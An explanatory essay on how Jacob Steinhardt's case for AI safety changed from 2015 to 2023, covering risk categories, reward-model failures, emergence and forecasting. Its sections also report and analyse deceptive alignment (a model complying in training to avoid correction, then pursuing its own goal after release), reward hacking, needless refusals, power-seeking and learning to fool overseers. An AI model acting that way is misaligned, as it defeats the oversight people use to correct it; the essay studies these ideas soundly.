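# How Jacob Steinhardt's case for AI safety changed from 2015 to 2023

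## What did Steinhardt argue about AI safety in 2015?

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher who has written essays on the risks of artificial intelligence since 2015. He took the possibility of a worldwide catastrophe seriously from the first essay. Between 2015 and 2023, he changed his views on when the danger might arrive, how it would come about, what counts as evidence for it and what researchers should do.

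In 2015 Steinhardt was a PhD student at Stanford. Steinhardt's adviser was the computer scientist Percy Liang, according to SCAI's profile *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), and the thesis was titled "Learning from Untrusted Data". Steinhardt is now an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and chief executive of Transluce, an AI research organisation, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*.

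AI risk was a small field that had just received a large donation. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the future of AI and the dangers it may pose to civilisation, which Brundage (2015) reviewed in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. By comparison, the two best-known organisations in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute also circulated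 a list of problems for researchers to work on, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015).

Few academics had taken up AI safety. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the researcher David McAllester wrote that most computer scientists "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". Steinhardt wanted to reach these sceptical colleagues.

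### Ordinary engineering

Steinhardt published *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* in June 2015, after Liang and Nate Soares of MIRI commented on a draft. He argued that AI deserves the kind of safety engineering that people give to a bridge, even in the short term. He also argued, tentatively, that it deserves further precautions in the long term.

On the first question, Steinhardt attributes the difficulty to the statistical models that learning algorithms produce, not to careless programmers, and he praises the field's open-source tools. The models are opaque. A model may have hundreds of thousands of parameters (few by today's standards), and practitioners who want to know why it went wrong have to examine its mistakes and look for the input features that weighed most. A learned model is also monolithic: it lacks the separately changeable parts from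 which programmers usually build large systems. Chaining several small models together can make the problem worse, which Steinhardt illustrates with a slogan from D. Sculley and colleagues, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Each model fits its training inputs, so when engineers retrain one model, the next in the chain receives unfamiliar inputs.

Steinhardt also argued that learned models are fragile, because their performance can become arbitrarily bad when the inputs shift away from the training data. His example is a classifier whose accuracy drops from 92% on one dataset to 58% on a superficially similar one. The figures actually come from two different models in Daumé and Marcu's *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers* (2006), both tested on transcripts of personal conversations. The task was to sort mentions in text into types such as person, organisation and weapon. A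 model trained only on news got 57.6% right. The 92.1% belongs to Daumé and Marcu's own adaptation method, which learned from 23,000 news examples and 1,000 conversational ones. The news-only result is still bad enough to support his point, because a program that answered "person" every time would have scored 77.8%.

The last defect is that researchers have a poor understanding of when a model will work. Theory provides little assurance unless the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Steinhardt distinguishes this problem of predicting what a model will do in a new situation from opacity, where researchers cannot explain what the model is doing now.

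Steinhardt expected machine-learning researchers to accept all of this, and his only complaint was that so few of them worked on it. It was a shrewd place to start because a reader who dismissed concerns about superintelligence could still agree that the field lacked methods like those engineers use to build bridges.

### The case for extra precautions

For the second question, Steinhardt sets the threshold at global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that could materially affect a large fraction of the world's population. In Steinhardt's view, a system that harms a few people creates a legal liability and perhaps does not justify a major effort. The threshold is still well short of extinction, and a long worldwide economic slump would meet it.

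The risks below can be sorted into misuse and misalignment, two terms that Steinhardt did not use in 2015. Misuse is harm from people who use AI systems for bad ends. Misalignment occurs when a system's behaviour or goals differ from what its developers want, even when they try to prevent it. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* similarly distinguishes "intentional misuse" from "catastrophic accidents". Steinhardt later co-wrote papers on the second kind of risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior", and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes alignment as "steering ML systems".

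The first item on Steinhardt's list is cyber-attacks, a form of misuse. Attacks were already growing more common, and more physical devices were going online. A small group with the right software could quickly gain a decisive military advantage by taking over large numbers of cars and using them as weapons. Governments would struggle to control the spread of the technology because AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, needs no particular raw material. Steinhardt also anticipates the objection that a small team would lack computing power. He answers that the team could first hijack other people's computers, and that the largest such network at the time had spanned 30 million machines.

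Steinhardt also treats autonomous weapons mostly as a misuse risk. Small, cheap drones that are hard to detect would be useful to both terrorists and governments. He adds that powerful autonomous systems could also do great damage by malfunctioning.

"Mis-optimization" is the one clear case of misalignment. A highly capable AI might acquire a great deal of power and use it to pursue too narrow a goal. By "highly capable", Steinhardt means able to outperform humans in all or almost all domains. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the published version of the Future of Life Institute's list, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible and which can empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. Steinhardt admits that a catastrophe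 from mis-optimization "may seem implausible at face value" and bases his case for it on the argument about knowledge and values below.

The remaining two risks fit neither term, because nobody need mean any harm and each system may be doing what its developers intended. If AI quickly took over many jobs, unemployment could jump before governments had a policy ready, and social stability could suffer around the world. As people hand more tasks to systems they do not understand, they may also lose the ability to intervene. Steinhardt points to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and imagines similarly opaque systems being used to run a government or an economy.

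Steinhardt considers each of the five risks "individually unlikely but not implausible" and gives two reasons to worry about them. The first is that small risks add up. Steinhardt gives no numbers, but if each risk had a 3% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Risks that nobody has identified yet would raise it further. The second reason is that a cluster of near misses may point to an underlying principle that makes AI dangerous. This is in slight tension with the first reason, because risks with a common cause tend to happen together, which lowers the chance of at least one if the individual odds are fixed. But finding a common principle would give grounds to raise the individual odds. Neither argument works if the odds are close to zero to begin with, so both depend on the claim that the risks are "not implausible", which Steinhardt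 supports with scenarios rather than estimates.

More generally, Steinhardt thinks it is clear that AI will eventually outperform humans in essentially every domain, and he doubts that humanity would then keep direct influence over its future without specific measures. He argues that AI would be harder to control than other engineered systems for several reasons. An AI may act like an agent, with a far larger range of possible behaviours than people intuitively expect. It may learn from experience much faster than humans, so that its abilities change too fast for trial and error. It will also work in an open-ended domain. A bridge has few tasks, mainly to stay up, and engineers can ensure it performs them by relying on well-understood properties such as tensile strength, but no short list of properties is known to make a general AI safe.

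### Knowledge and values

Steinhardt claims that machine learning makes it easy for an AI to acquire knowledge and hard for it to acquire values. Step by step, the argument is this:

1. An AI system forms its model of the world from data, and uses the model to make predictions.
2. A false belief tends to show up as a failed prediction, which the system can use to correct itself.
3. A wrong value need not cause any failed prediction. A system can foresee the results of its actions perfectly and still aim at the wrong results.
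4. Correction therefore has to come from people, and people are poor witnesses. They are often mistaken about what they value, they often act immorally, and their values change over time.
5. Better knowledge makes a system more capable. Capability can thus run ahead of values, and a highly capable AI with harmful aims is possible.

Learning values is at best "weakly supervised", meaning that the training data contain indirect hints about the right answer instead of the answer itself. Steinhardt calls the asymmetry "fundamental". Separately, he observes that with the tools of 2015, programmers wrote the system's goal by hand in almost every case. The exception was inverse reinforcement learning, a new technique for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour.

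The observation about tools no longer holds. Developers now train language models on human feedback, so the goal, or something close to it, does come from data. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) calls this method a cornerstone of alignment for language models.

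But reward models are "proxies, not ground truth", according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The text lists common failures, such as models that grow wordy because the reward model scores longer answers higher, or that refuse too many requests because the reward for safety outweighs the other rewards. Biases among the people who make the comparisons also carry over. Steinhardt had warned of a similar problem when he wrote that any fully labelled data about values would probably contain systematic errors.

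*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward for an output as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable the output really is, s is an irrelevant feature that the reward model has learned to score highly, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. Tuning multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ). A small λ means the developers prioritise reward and let the model move far from its starting point.

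As an invented example, let α be 0.8. One answer has q = 0.9 and s = 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.74. A worse answer has q = 0.7 and s = 1, which gives 0.76. If the two were equally likely at the start, the tuned model prefers the worse answer by about 1.2 to 1 with λ = 0.1, and by about 7.4 to 1 with λ = 0.01. The reward model is mostly right, but optimising harder for its reward still makes the outcome worse. Testing the reward model on familiar examples may not reveal the problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that high accuracy on such examples does not guarantee good behaviour after tuning.

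*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes a stronger position, close to Steinhardt's word "fundamental". It argues that the failures are structural and that better data will not fix them, because a preference ranking only records what somebody clicked in a particular context, and developers then freeze the reward model and optimise against it. The point about freezing is weaker, because some developers now retrain the reward model repeatedly, a practice that *Preference learning in shades of gray* also describes. But each new round of judgements still comes from people, or from AI judges whose systematic errors may feed back into training.

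Steinhardt's central point, that a wrong aim need not cause a failed prediction, therefore holds, but his conclusion is too broad in two ways. First, a model that learns to predict human writing also learns a good deal about what people approve of, and its mistakes about this do show up as failed predictions. Getting a system to act on that knowledge remains hard. Second, people notice many wrong aims themselves, such as when an answer is too long or a refusal is needless, and developers can then adjust the training. His argument is strongest when an output satisfies the people who judge it but is wrong in a way they cannot see.

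### Research, objections and hedges

Steinhardt names five kinds of research that could begin immediately. Value learning would replace hand-written goals with goals inferred from data. Better theory of weakly supervised learning would show when an algorithm can recover something it observes only indirectly, such as a person's values. Formal verification would involve stating the properties a system should have and proving that it has them. Stating them is already a problem, because nobody knows how to formally define correct speech transcription. Transparency would let people follow a system's reasoning. Strategic assessment would involve working with economists and security experts to study particular dangers, such as the use of AI in cyber-attacks.

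Training on human feedback has since made a form of value learning routine, but it has not made the other items unnecessary. Such training does not enforce hard constraints, and safety rules may also need formal verification, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

A common objection in 2015 was that it was too early to discuss AI safety, and that the discussion would go better once the field had advanced. Steinhardt finds the objection "quite reasonable in the abstract" but replies that researchers already understand some of the risks, that some will materialise in the medium term, and that much of the work would make existing systems more usable anyway. Russell and colleagues instead compare safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They also recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours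 before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. Steinhardt's argument is easier for a sceptic to accept because it doesn't depend on any particular chance of human-level AI. It is a stronger argument for research on transparency and robustness than for research on controlling a system that outperforms everyone, which has less obvious benefits in the meantime.

Steinhardt also does not fully accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The 2015 essay states it more loosely, as the claim that beliefs and values are independent of each other, and Steinhardt rejects this "in its strongest form" without giving a reason. The rejection matters little, because the argument about knowledge and values is about which minds training is likely to produce, rather than which minds are possible, as in Bostrom's thesis, and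 Steinhardt notes that the argument often leads to similar conclusions.

The essay is cautious throughout. Steinhardt writes that the point is "not to be alarmist" and that AI will probably be good for humanity on balance. He gives no probability of catastrophe and no date for highly capable AI, saying only that the day when AI outperforms humans in essentially every domain will not "come soon". He expects many of the listed risks to arrive somewhat earlier than that.

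## Why did Steinhardt come to think larger models would fail in new ways?

### Two research agendas

After the 2015 essay, Steinhardt co-wrote two papers that set out safety problems for machine-learning researchers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) was narrower than the essay. It left out cyber-attacks, weapons and unemployment and described five problems that could lead to accidents, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking, or pursuing the specified goal at the expense of the one its designers intended). The other three problems are getting the robot to behave well when people can check its work only occasionally, letting it experiment without doing something dangerous such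 as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and preparing it to work on a factory floor when it learned in an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) set aside superintelligence on the grounds that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Steinhardt's 2015 case for extra precautions had depended on the possibility of a global catastrophe, but the problems in the 2016 paper would be worth solving even without one.

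In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues widened the scope again, emphasizing long-term risks and rare, extreme events. Their four problems were robustness to unusual events and attacks, monitoring, alignment, and "external safety", which includes using machine learning to defend against cyber-attacks. This put misuse back on the list. Monitoring included searching a model for abilities that nobody knew it had, which the 2015 list did not cover. They observed that learned models often acquire abilities spontaneously as they grow. They also warned that safety methods for ordinary software might not work for machine learning, just as methods for electromechanical hardware had not worked for software.

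### Engineering and Philosophy

Steinhardt wrote about these unplanned abilities in a series of blog essays in January 2022. The introduction, *More Is Different for AI*, contrasts two ways of thinking about AI risk. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor now but likely to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible with present technology. The best-known example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI asked to make paperclips that turns the entire planet into paperclip factories.

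Engineers and philosophers agree that misaligned objectives are a problem. Engineers are persuaded by cases like Facebook's recommender system, and philosophers by conceptual arguments, which also lead them to think the problem could threaten humanity's existence. The two groups disagree more about robustness. A philosopher may expect more data to fix the mistakes of self-driving cars, and worry instead about situations in which people cannot supply the right data even in principle.

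Steinhardt writes that he began "mostly on the Engineering side", though with more sympathy for Philosophy than the typical machine-learning researcher, whose sympathy he puts at about 0%. He attributes his change of mind to thinking, discussions with others and watching the field since he entered it in 2011, rather than to any one result. He came to give Philosophy more weight, but he had already engaged with Bostrom's ideas in his 2015 essay. He added an argument for thought experiments that starts from the engineers' own premises.

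### Trends that break

The series takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that changes in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed densely together produces a nuclear reaction. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from an increase in scale, and reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes. Emergence can also be gradual, as when denser populations allowed more people to specialise in work other than farming.

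Steinhardt gives four main examples from AI:

- **Storage.** Warren Weaver suggested statistical translation in 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. The training data, 2.87 million sentences, would have been difficult to use earlier. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars.
- **Computing power and data.** Deep neural networks tend to lose to simpler methods when resources are scarce and pull far ahead when they are plentiful.
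- **Few-shot learning.** OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could perform a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. Its translation score rose from 5 to 25 between the versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters. The score, BLEU, measures overlap with human translations.
- **Grokking.** On certain artificial mathematical datasets, networks answered every training question correctly after 1,000 steps of training but failed almost every new one. After around 100,000 steps their accuracy on new questions suddenly rose, and it was nearly perfect by 1 million.

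Steinhardt's central argument is that engineers' own method of forecasting gives them a reason to supplement it. They extend trends, which works only while the trends continue. He dates the four breaks to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, so the gaps between them shrink from twenty years to five to one. Anyone who believes in extending trends should extend this one too and expect breaks to become more frequent, which would make extrapolation alone unreliable.

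Steinhardt concedes that selection bias and recency effects probably distort the list, though he offers to bet on further phase transitions. These biases weaken his case more than he acknowledges. Grokking on small artificial datasets is hardly comparable to the arrival of machine learning, and anyone compiling such a list in 2022 would remember recent curiosities better than those of the 1990s. Four dates are also too few to show that breaks are becoming more frequent. The list still supports a weaker argument. If trends have broken several times without much warning, extrapolation alone is unreliable, whether or not the breaks are speeding up.

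A reader objected in the comments that all of Steinhardt's evidence is itself empirical, and that it shows at most that phase transitions are hard to predict, not that philosophers predict them better. Steinhardt replied that he considers neither approach superior. He thinks machine-learning researchers rely by default 95% on data and 5% on philosophy, and he would advise something closer to 50/50. He puts himself at 70/30 and considers 30/70 reasonable too, but not 95/5 or 5/95. His reply includes no evidence that philosophers predict phase transitions better, so thought experiments still need their own record of successful predictions.

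### Thought experiments and a strange failure

*Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022) describes three anchors, which are classes of things similar enough to future AI systems to base predictions on. Current systems are the obvious anchor, but they do not show abilities that have yet to emerge. Humans are the second. Comparing future systems to humans suggests that they will plan over months and learn a subject from one reading of a textbook, but it can also lead people to imagine machines as too human. The third anchor is a perfect optimiser. Steinhardt notes that someone reasoning from it would correctly predict that language models repeat common falsehoods, since they are built to produce probable text, not truthful text. The same person would also predict that systems with widely different goals seek power, because power is useful for most goals.

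This record is weak. Researchers had already demonstrated the falsehoods when Steinhardt wrote, so the thought experiment explains a known result. The argument about power concerns ideal optimisers, not trained networks. Steinhardt thinks thought experiments are useful for identifying large problems but unreliable on details. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

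In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current systems a weight of 4, complex systems (such as economies, ecosystems and brains) 3, thought experiments 2 and humans only 0.3. One commenter doubted that such weights mean anything unless they are applied to a specific question. Steinhardt granted that concrete questions are better but thought the numbers would reveal hidden disagreements. His weights show that he was still more of an engineer than a philosopher and already took complex systems seriously.

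In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt works through a thought experiment called deceptive alignment. He imagines a model that is a perfect optimiser with a goal of its own, which developers are training to do something else. If the model pursued its own goal during training, the training would change it. It would achieve its goal better by producing exactly what the developers reward, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursuing its own goal after release.

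The argument requires a model that cares about the distant future. As an invented example, suppose training lasts 100 steps and each step spent on the model's own goal is worth 1 to it, discounted by γᵗ for a step t steps away. A model that pursues its goal throughout training without being corrected, and then loses that goal, gets a total of (1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ). A model that waits until release and then pursues its goal forever gets γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, waiting is worth about 905, compared with 95 for not waiting. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth about 0.0003, compared with 10.

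Steinhardt at first found the story "pretty crazy and implausible". He thought this was because it required long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, which models lacked at the time. Because both abilities help with many tasks, he came to expect that they could emerge without anyone designing them. Other doubts remained. A model that really wants what its developers want scores just as well in training, so the argument does not show which kind of model training will produce. A model may also learn what its developers want before it can plan far ahead. And most agents, including humans, do not maximise any single reward.

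He therefore expects "something kind of like the story above", though with many different details. Networks might, for instance, develop drives, coherent patterns of behaviour comparable to hunger or curiosity in people. He recommends supervising how a model reaches its outputs as well as the outputs themselves, because a model can do well in training and still fail badly afterwards.

Steinhardt compares building larger AI models to building the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi made in Chicago from layers of uranium. Nothing would happen with 56 layers, but an unsupervised pile of 57 would have killed everyone nearby within two hours. Fermi knew the threshold from theory and careful measurement, and he had cadmium rods ready to slow the reaction. Steinhardt writes that AI researchers have no comparable measurements or means of control.

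### What experiments can still show

In the last of the series' four claims, directed at the philosophers, Steinhardt argues that well-chosen experiments on present systems reveal a great deal about future ones, even across phase transitions. He cites adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, which researchers discovered in 2013. As far as he knew, they still affected every neural network in 2022, and the main partial remedy had stayed the same. He also points to biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria and made discoveries that held for far more complex organisms.

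This is compatible with the claim that trends break, because a new ability can appear while other properties of networks persist. It is hard to predict which properties will persist, and Steinhardt admits that the reasons they do often become obvious only in hindsight. One commenter pointed out that the biologists already knew a lot about the complex organisms they wanted to explain. AI researchers are more like aliens studying bacteria to learn about humans they have never met, because they can't yet observe the future models they want to understand.

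The claim makes Steinhardt more hopeful than many philosophers. He thinks networks tend to generalise in natural ways, so "do what humans actually want" is one of fairly few things a network might learn from human feedback. Researchers would then need only a little more information to steer training towards it, perhaps from better tools for examining networks' internals. He accepts that experiments would be useless on a deceptive AI much smarter than its examiners, and concludes that researchers should avoid ever building one.

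### Are the jumps real?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed the evidence for emergence, arguing that many of the apparent jumps in ability result from how researchers score the models. They cite Steinhardt's essay among the warnings that larger models might acquire dangerous abilities without notice.

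Their explanation is based on how answers are scored. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model has probability p of getting each token right, and an answer counts as correct only when all L tokens are right, its accuracy is roughly pᴸ. Suppose p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow. On five-token answers, accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump, but the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

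Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With a larger test set, even the small models scored above chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. They also class BLEU as a sharp measure, which weakens Steinhardt's translation example. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of human-level AI that "we should be able to see it coming". In the paper, he and his colleagues were more careful, writing that they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

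Much of Steinhardt's argument, including his examples of cheap storage and computing power, does not depend on sharp jumps. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that researchers use "emergence" both for sudden improvements and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Steinhardt's definition allows for gradual change, and a gradual ability can still surprise developers who were not looking for it. Sharp jumps do matter for his claim that some failures might appear too quickly for developers to fix them afterwards, and for the comparison with Fermi's pile. Even for these, a smooth measure helps only if researchers know in advance what to measure. All-or-nothing scores are also sometimes right. For example, a program for breaking into a computer is of little use if it is 90% correct.

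More recent experiments suggest that some jumps are real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points and data order. On tasks such as adding long numbers, the models tended to split into those that succeeded and those that failed, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, but any single series of models could show a leap. They found a similar split across 80 runs in which they partly reset and retrained a language model with 500 million parameters. A model three times the size reliably relearned the task.

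Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They studied five sizes of language model, training each ten times. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the small models never succeeded, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Success came abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is better evidence than a steep curve because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of measure and has an identifiable mechanism.

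These models are tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters in the second study, and the tasks are simple. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. But the results complicate Schaeffer's reassurance. A developer who can afford to train a very large model only once gets one draw from the distribution, and a smooth average over many runs would not show which side of a split that model will fall on.

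### Complex systems

In April 2023 Steinhardt published an essay on why complex systems are hard to control. He credits much of the thinking to Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the 2021 agenda, who had been a PhD student in his lab and an early proponent of the idea. A complex adaptive system, such as a market or an ecosystem, has many parts that adapt to their environment and to one another. Attempts to control such systems often backfire. For example, when a city builds a highway to relieve congestion, the extra space can attract enough new drivers to make congestion worse.

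Steinhardt argues that three standard tools of engineering fall short here:

- **Reliability.** A government might test a public message on many audiences and send it through several channels, but people can react against the message itself.
- **Modularity.** The US constitution separates the branches of government, but over time each has found ways to extend its power. In 2015 Steinhardt had listed the lack of separate parts as a defect of learned models. He now thought modularity almost impossible to achieve in any complex adaptive system.
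- **Redundancy.** Spare parts make a bridge safer. In a complex system, several parts often do the same job without anyone having planned it, so an intervention on one of them may change little. Closing a street to traffic may just fill the streets nearby.

He also warns of emergent goals, which a system has but its designers and parts do not. For example, ant colonies find food and defend themselves although each ant follows simple rules, and bureaucracies tend to preserve themselves and grow.

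His remedies differ from those of 2015, when he mainly proposed technical research. He suggests not building certain systems at all, a limit biologists already accept for some engineered viruses. He also suggests starting training with high-quality oversight. A model that starts with careless human judges may learn to fool them and then get better at deception as the judges improve, much as bacteria evolve resistance when patients take too low a dose of antibiotics. His other recommendations include training models to stop pursuing a goal past a certain point, avoiding feedback loops in which AI rapidly improves itself, and making models safe from the start of training instead of correcting them at the end. He also suggests using a variety of models so that some can check others, but notes Hendrycks's counterargument that competition among AIs with different goals could make the group behave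 worse.

One commenter called the main thesis partly circular, because if "complex" means hard to understand, complex systems are hard to control almost by definition. Steinhardt's definition avoids this, since it mentions only interacting parts that adapt. But he also treats emergence as a hallmark of such systems, and describes it as behaviour that observers cannot easily reduce to behaviour at smaller scales, which builds in some of the difficulty. The commenter's better objection was that the examples mostly describe a single attempt at control. A city that has built too many highways can try a toll next and learn from the result. The examples do not show that this kind of repeated correction usually fails, though it is less reassuring if the first failure is catastrophic.

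Steinhardt also raises the objection that markets are made of people and ecosystems of animals, which pursue their own aims, whereas the neurons in a network do not. He replies that groups of neurons might still come to act like agents. He suggests that in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, part of the brain sustains a compulsion and generates reasons not to give it up. This example shows at most that this can happen in a brain, which evolution shaped in a very different way from how networks are trained. He cites the Sydney chatbot as early evidence of goal-directed behaviour in language models, but concedes that emergent goals and resistance to change were "not yet commonplace" in deep networks.

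His other reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on what happens inside a network. Models interact with users, companies and other models, all of which do adapt. If AI writing assistants make one style easier to produce, that style may spread, enter the training data of later models and become harder to dislodge. The complex system here is the model together with the people around it, so engineers who test the model alone will not see how the whole system behaves.

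## How did Steinhardt's timelines and risk estimates change?

In 2015 Steinhardt wrote only that AI able to outperform people in essentially every domain would not come soon. He later gave a few numerical estimates in comments on the forum LessWrong. The estimates are for different questions, so they do not show whether his concern rose or fell.

### Numbers from comment threads

On 6 March 2018 Steinhardt gave a median estimate of about 50 years until AI, meaning even odds that it would arrive before about 2068. He guessed that the necessary safety research would take 10 to 30 years. On these estimates, the research would finish at least 20 years before the median date, although AI could arrive much earlier than that date. He called a fast take-off, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities in a short time, plausible but far from certain.

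In the first half of 2022, Steinhardt put the chance of success at "something like 85%", without defining success or setting a deadline. He was explaining why he was more optimistic than some others about alignment research. His main reason was that people would probably try most of the things one can think of.

The other number comes from a comment thread under harsimony's May 2022 post, *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*. Harsimony saw no existential threat from AI in the next 10 to 20 years, expecting companies to mostly build specialised tools instead of dangerous agents. When another commenter broadly agreed, Steinhardt was surprised and asked for their probability of existential catastrophe "conditional on 10-year timelines". His own was about 25%, which he said was higher than his unconditional estimate. The commenter answered 20%, taking "timelines" to mean the time until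 AI transforms society. They explained that they had been agreeing that AI would take longer than ten years.

Steinhardt's 25% applies only if transformative AI arrives within the decade, so it is not the chance of a catastrophe by 2032. If the chance of such early arrival were a hypothetical 20%, the risk from early AI would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. The two estimates from 2022 are compatible if failure means existential catastrophe, because an 85% chance of success then leaves a 15% overall risk, which is below 25%, as Steinhardt said it should be. Neither can be compared with 2018, because he gave a date that year but no probability of catastrophe.

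### The forecasting contest

There is better evidence about how Steinhardt's view of the pace of progress changed. In August 2021 his research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, and 60 to 70 people took part. MATH consists of competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. These were the results for 2022:

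| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and their median forecast of 52% for 2025 had seemed "wild" to him. Google's model Minerva almost reached 52% three years early.

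Luck explains much of the size of the miss on MATH. Google released the Minerva result on the day the forecasts came due. Had they come due a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, they would have been too high. But the forecasters also missed on MMLU, and a better-paid team with a strong record, Samotsvety, did little better on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Small prizes and Hypermind's interface, which limited how much uncertainty people could express, therefore don't fully explain the misses.

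Steinhardt concluded that AI abilities were advancing faster than forecasters expected while robustness, the only safety property in the contest, was advancing more slowly than they expected, which worried him. He also suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, though he had no recorded predictions to prove it. He based this on his own surprise, which he had published, and on anecdotes, such as a remark that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

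He then made his own forecasts in July 2022. He and his research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up data and revising their estimates, as he described in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. A year later, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions, according to his review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but neither result was a surprise. The 2021 contestants had expected only 21% on MATH by then.

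Steinhardt ranked the public forecasting site Metaculus slightly ahead of himself. AI experts in a separate tournament came third, that tournament's "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records) fourth, and the Hypermind forecasters last. This led him to revise his low opinion of expert predictions, which he had based on hallway conversations. He now thought experts could forecast well with some training and a reason to be careful.

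He also checked whether the reasoning behind his correct forecast was right. He had found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 percentage points on MATH, and by his count the actual gain was 18. He credited about 8 points to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions and most of the rest to the larger, better-trained GPT-4. He had forgotten that new models are usually trained on more data as well as being larger, and that they can be worse than older ones in some respects.

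Steinhardt acknowledged that two successful forecasts are a small sample. They also predicted exam scores only one year ahead, which is much easier than predicting when AI will outperform people at everything. The contest gave him good reason to expect faster progress than he had expected in 2021, but it did not produce a new estimate to replace the median of 50 years.

### GPT2030

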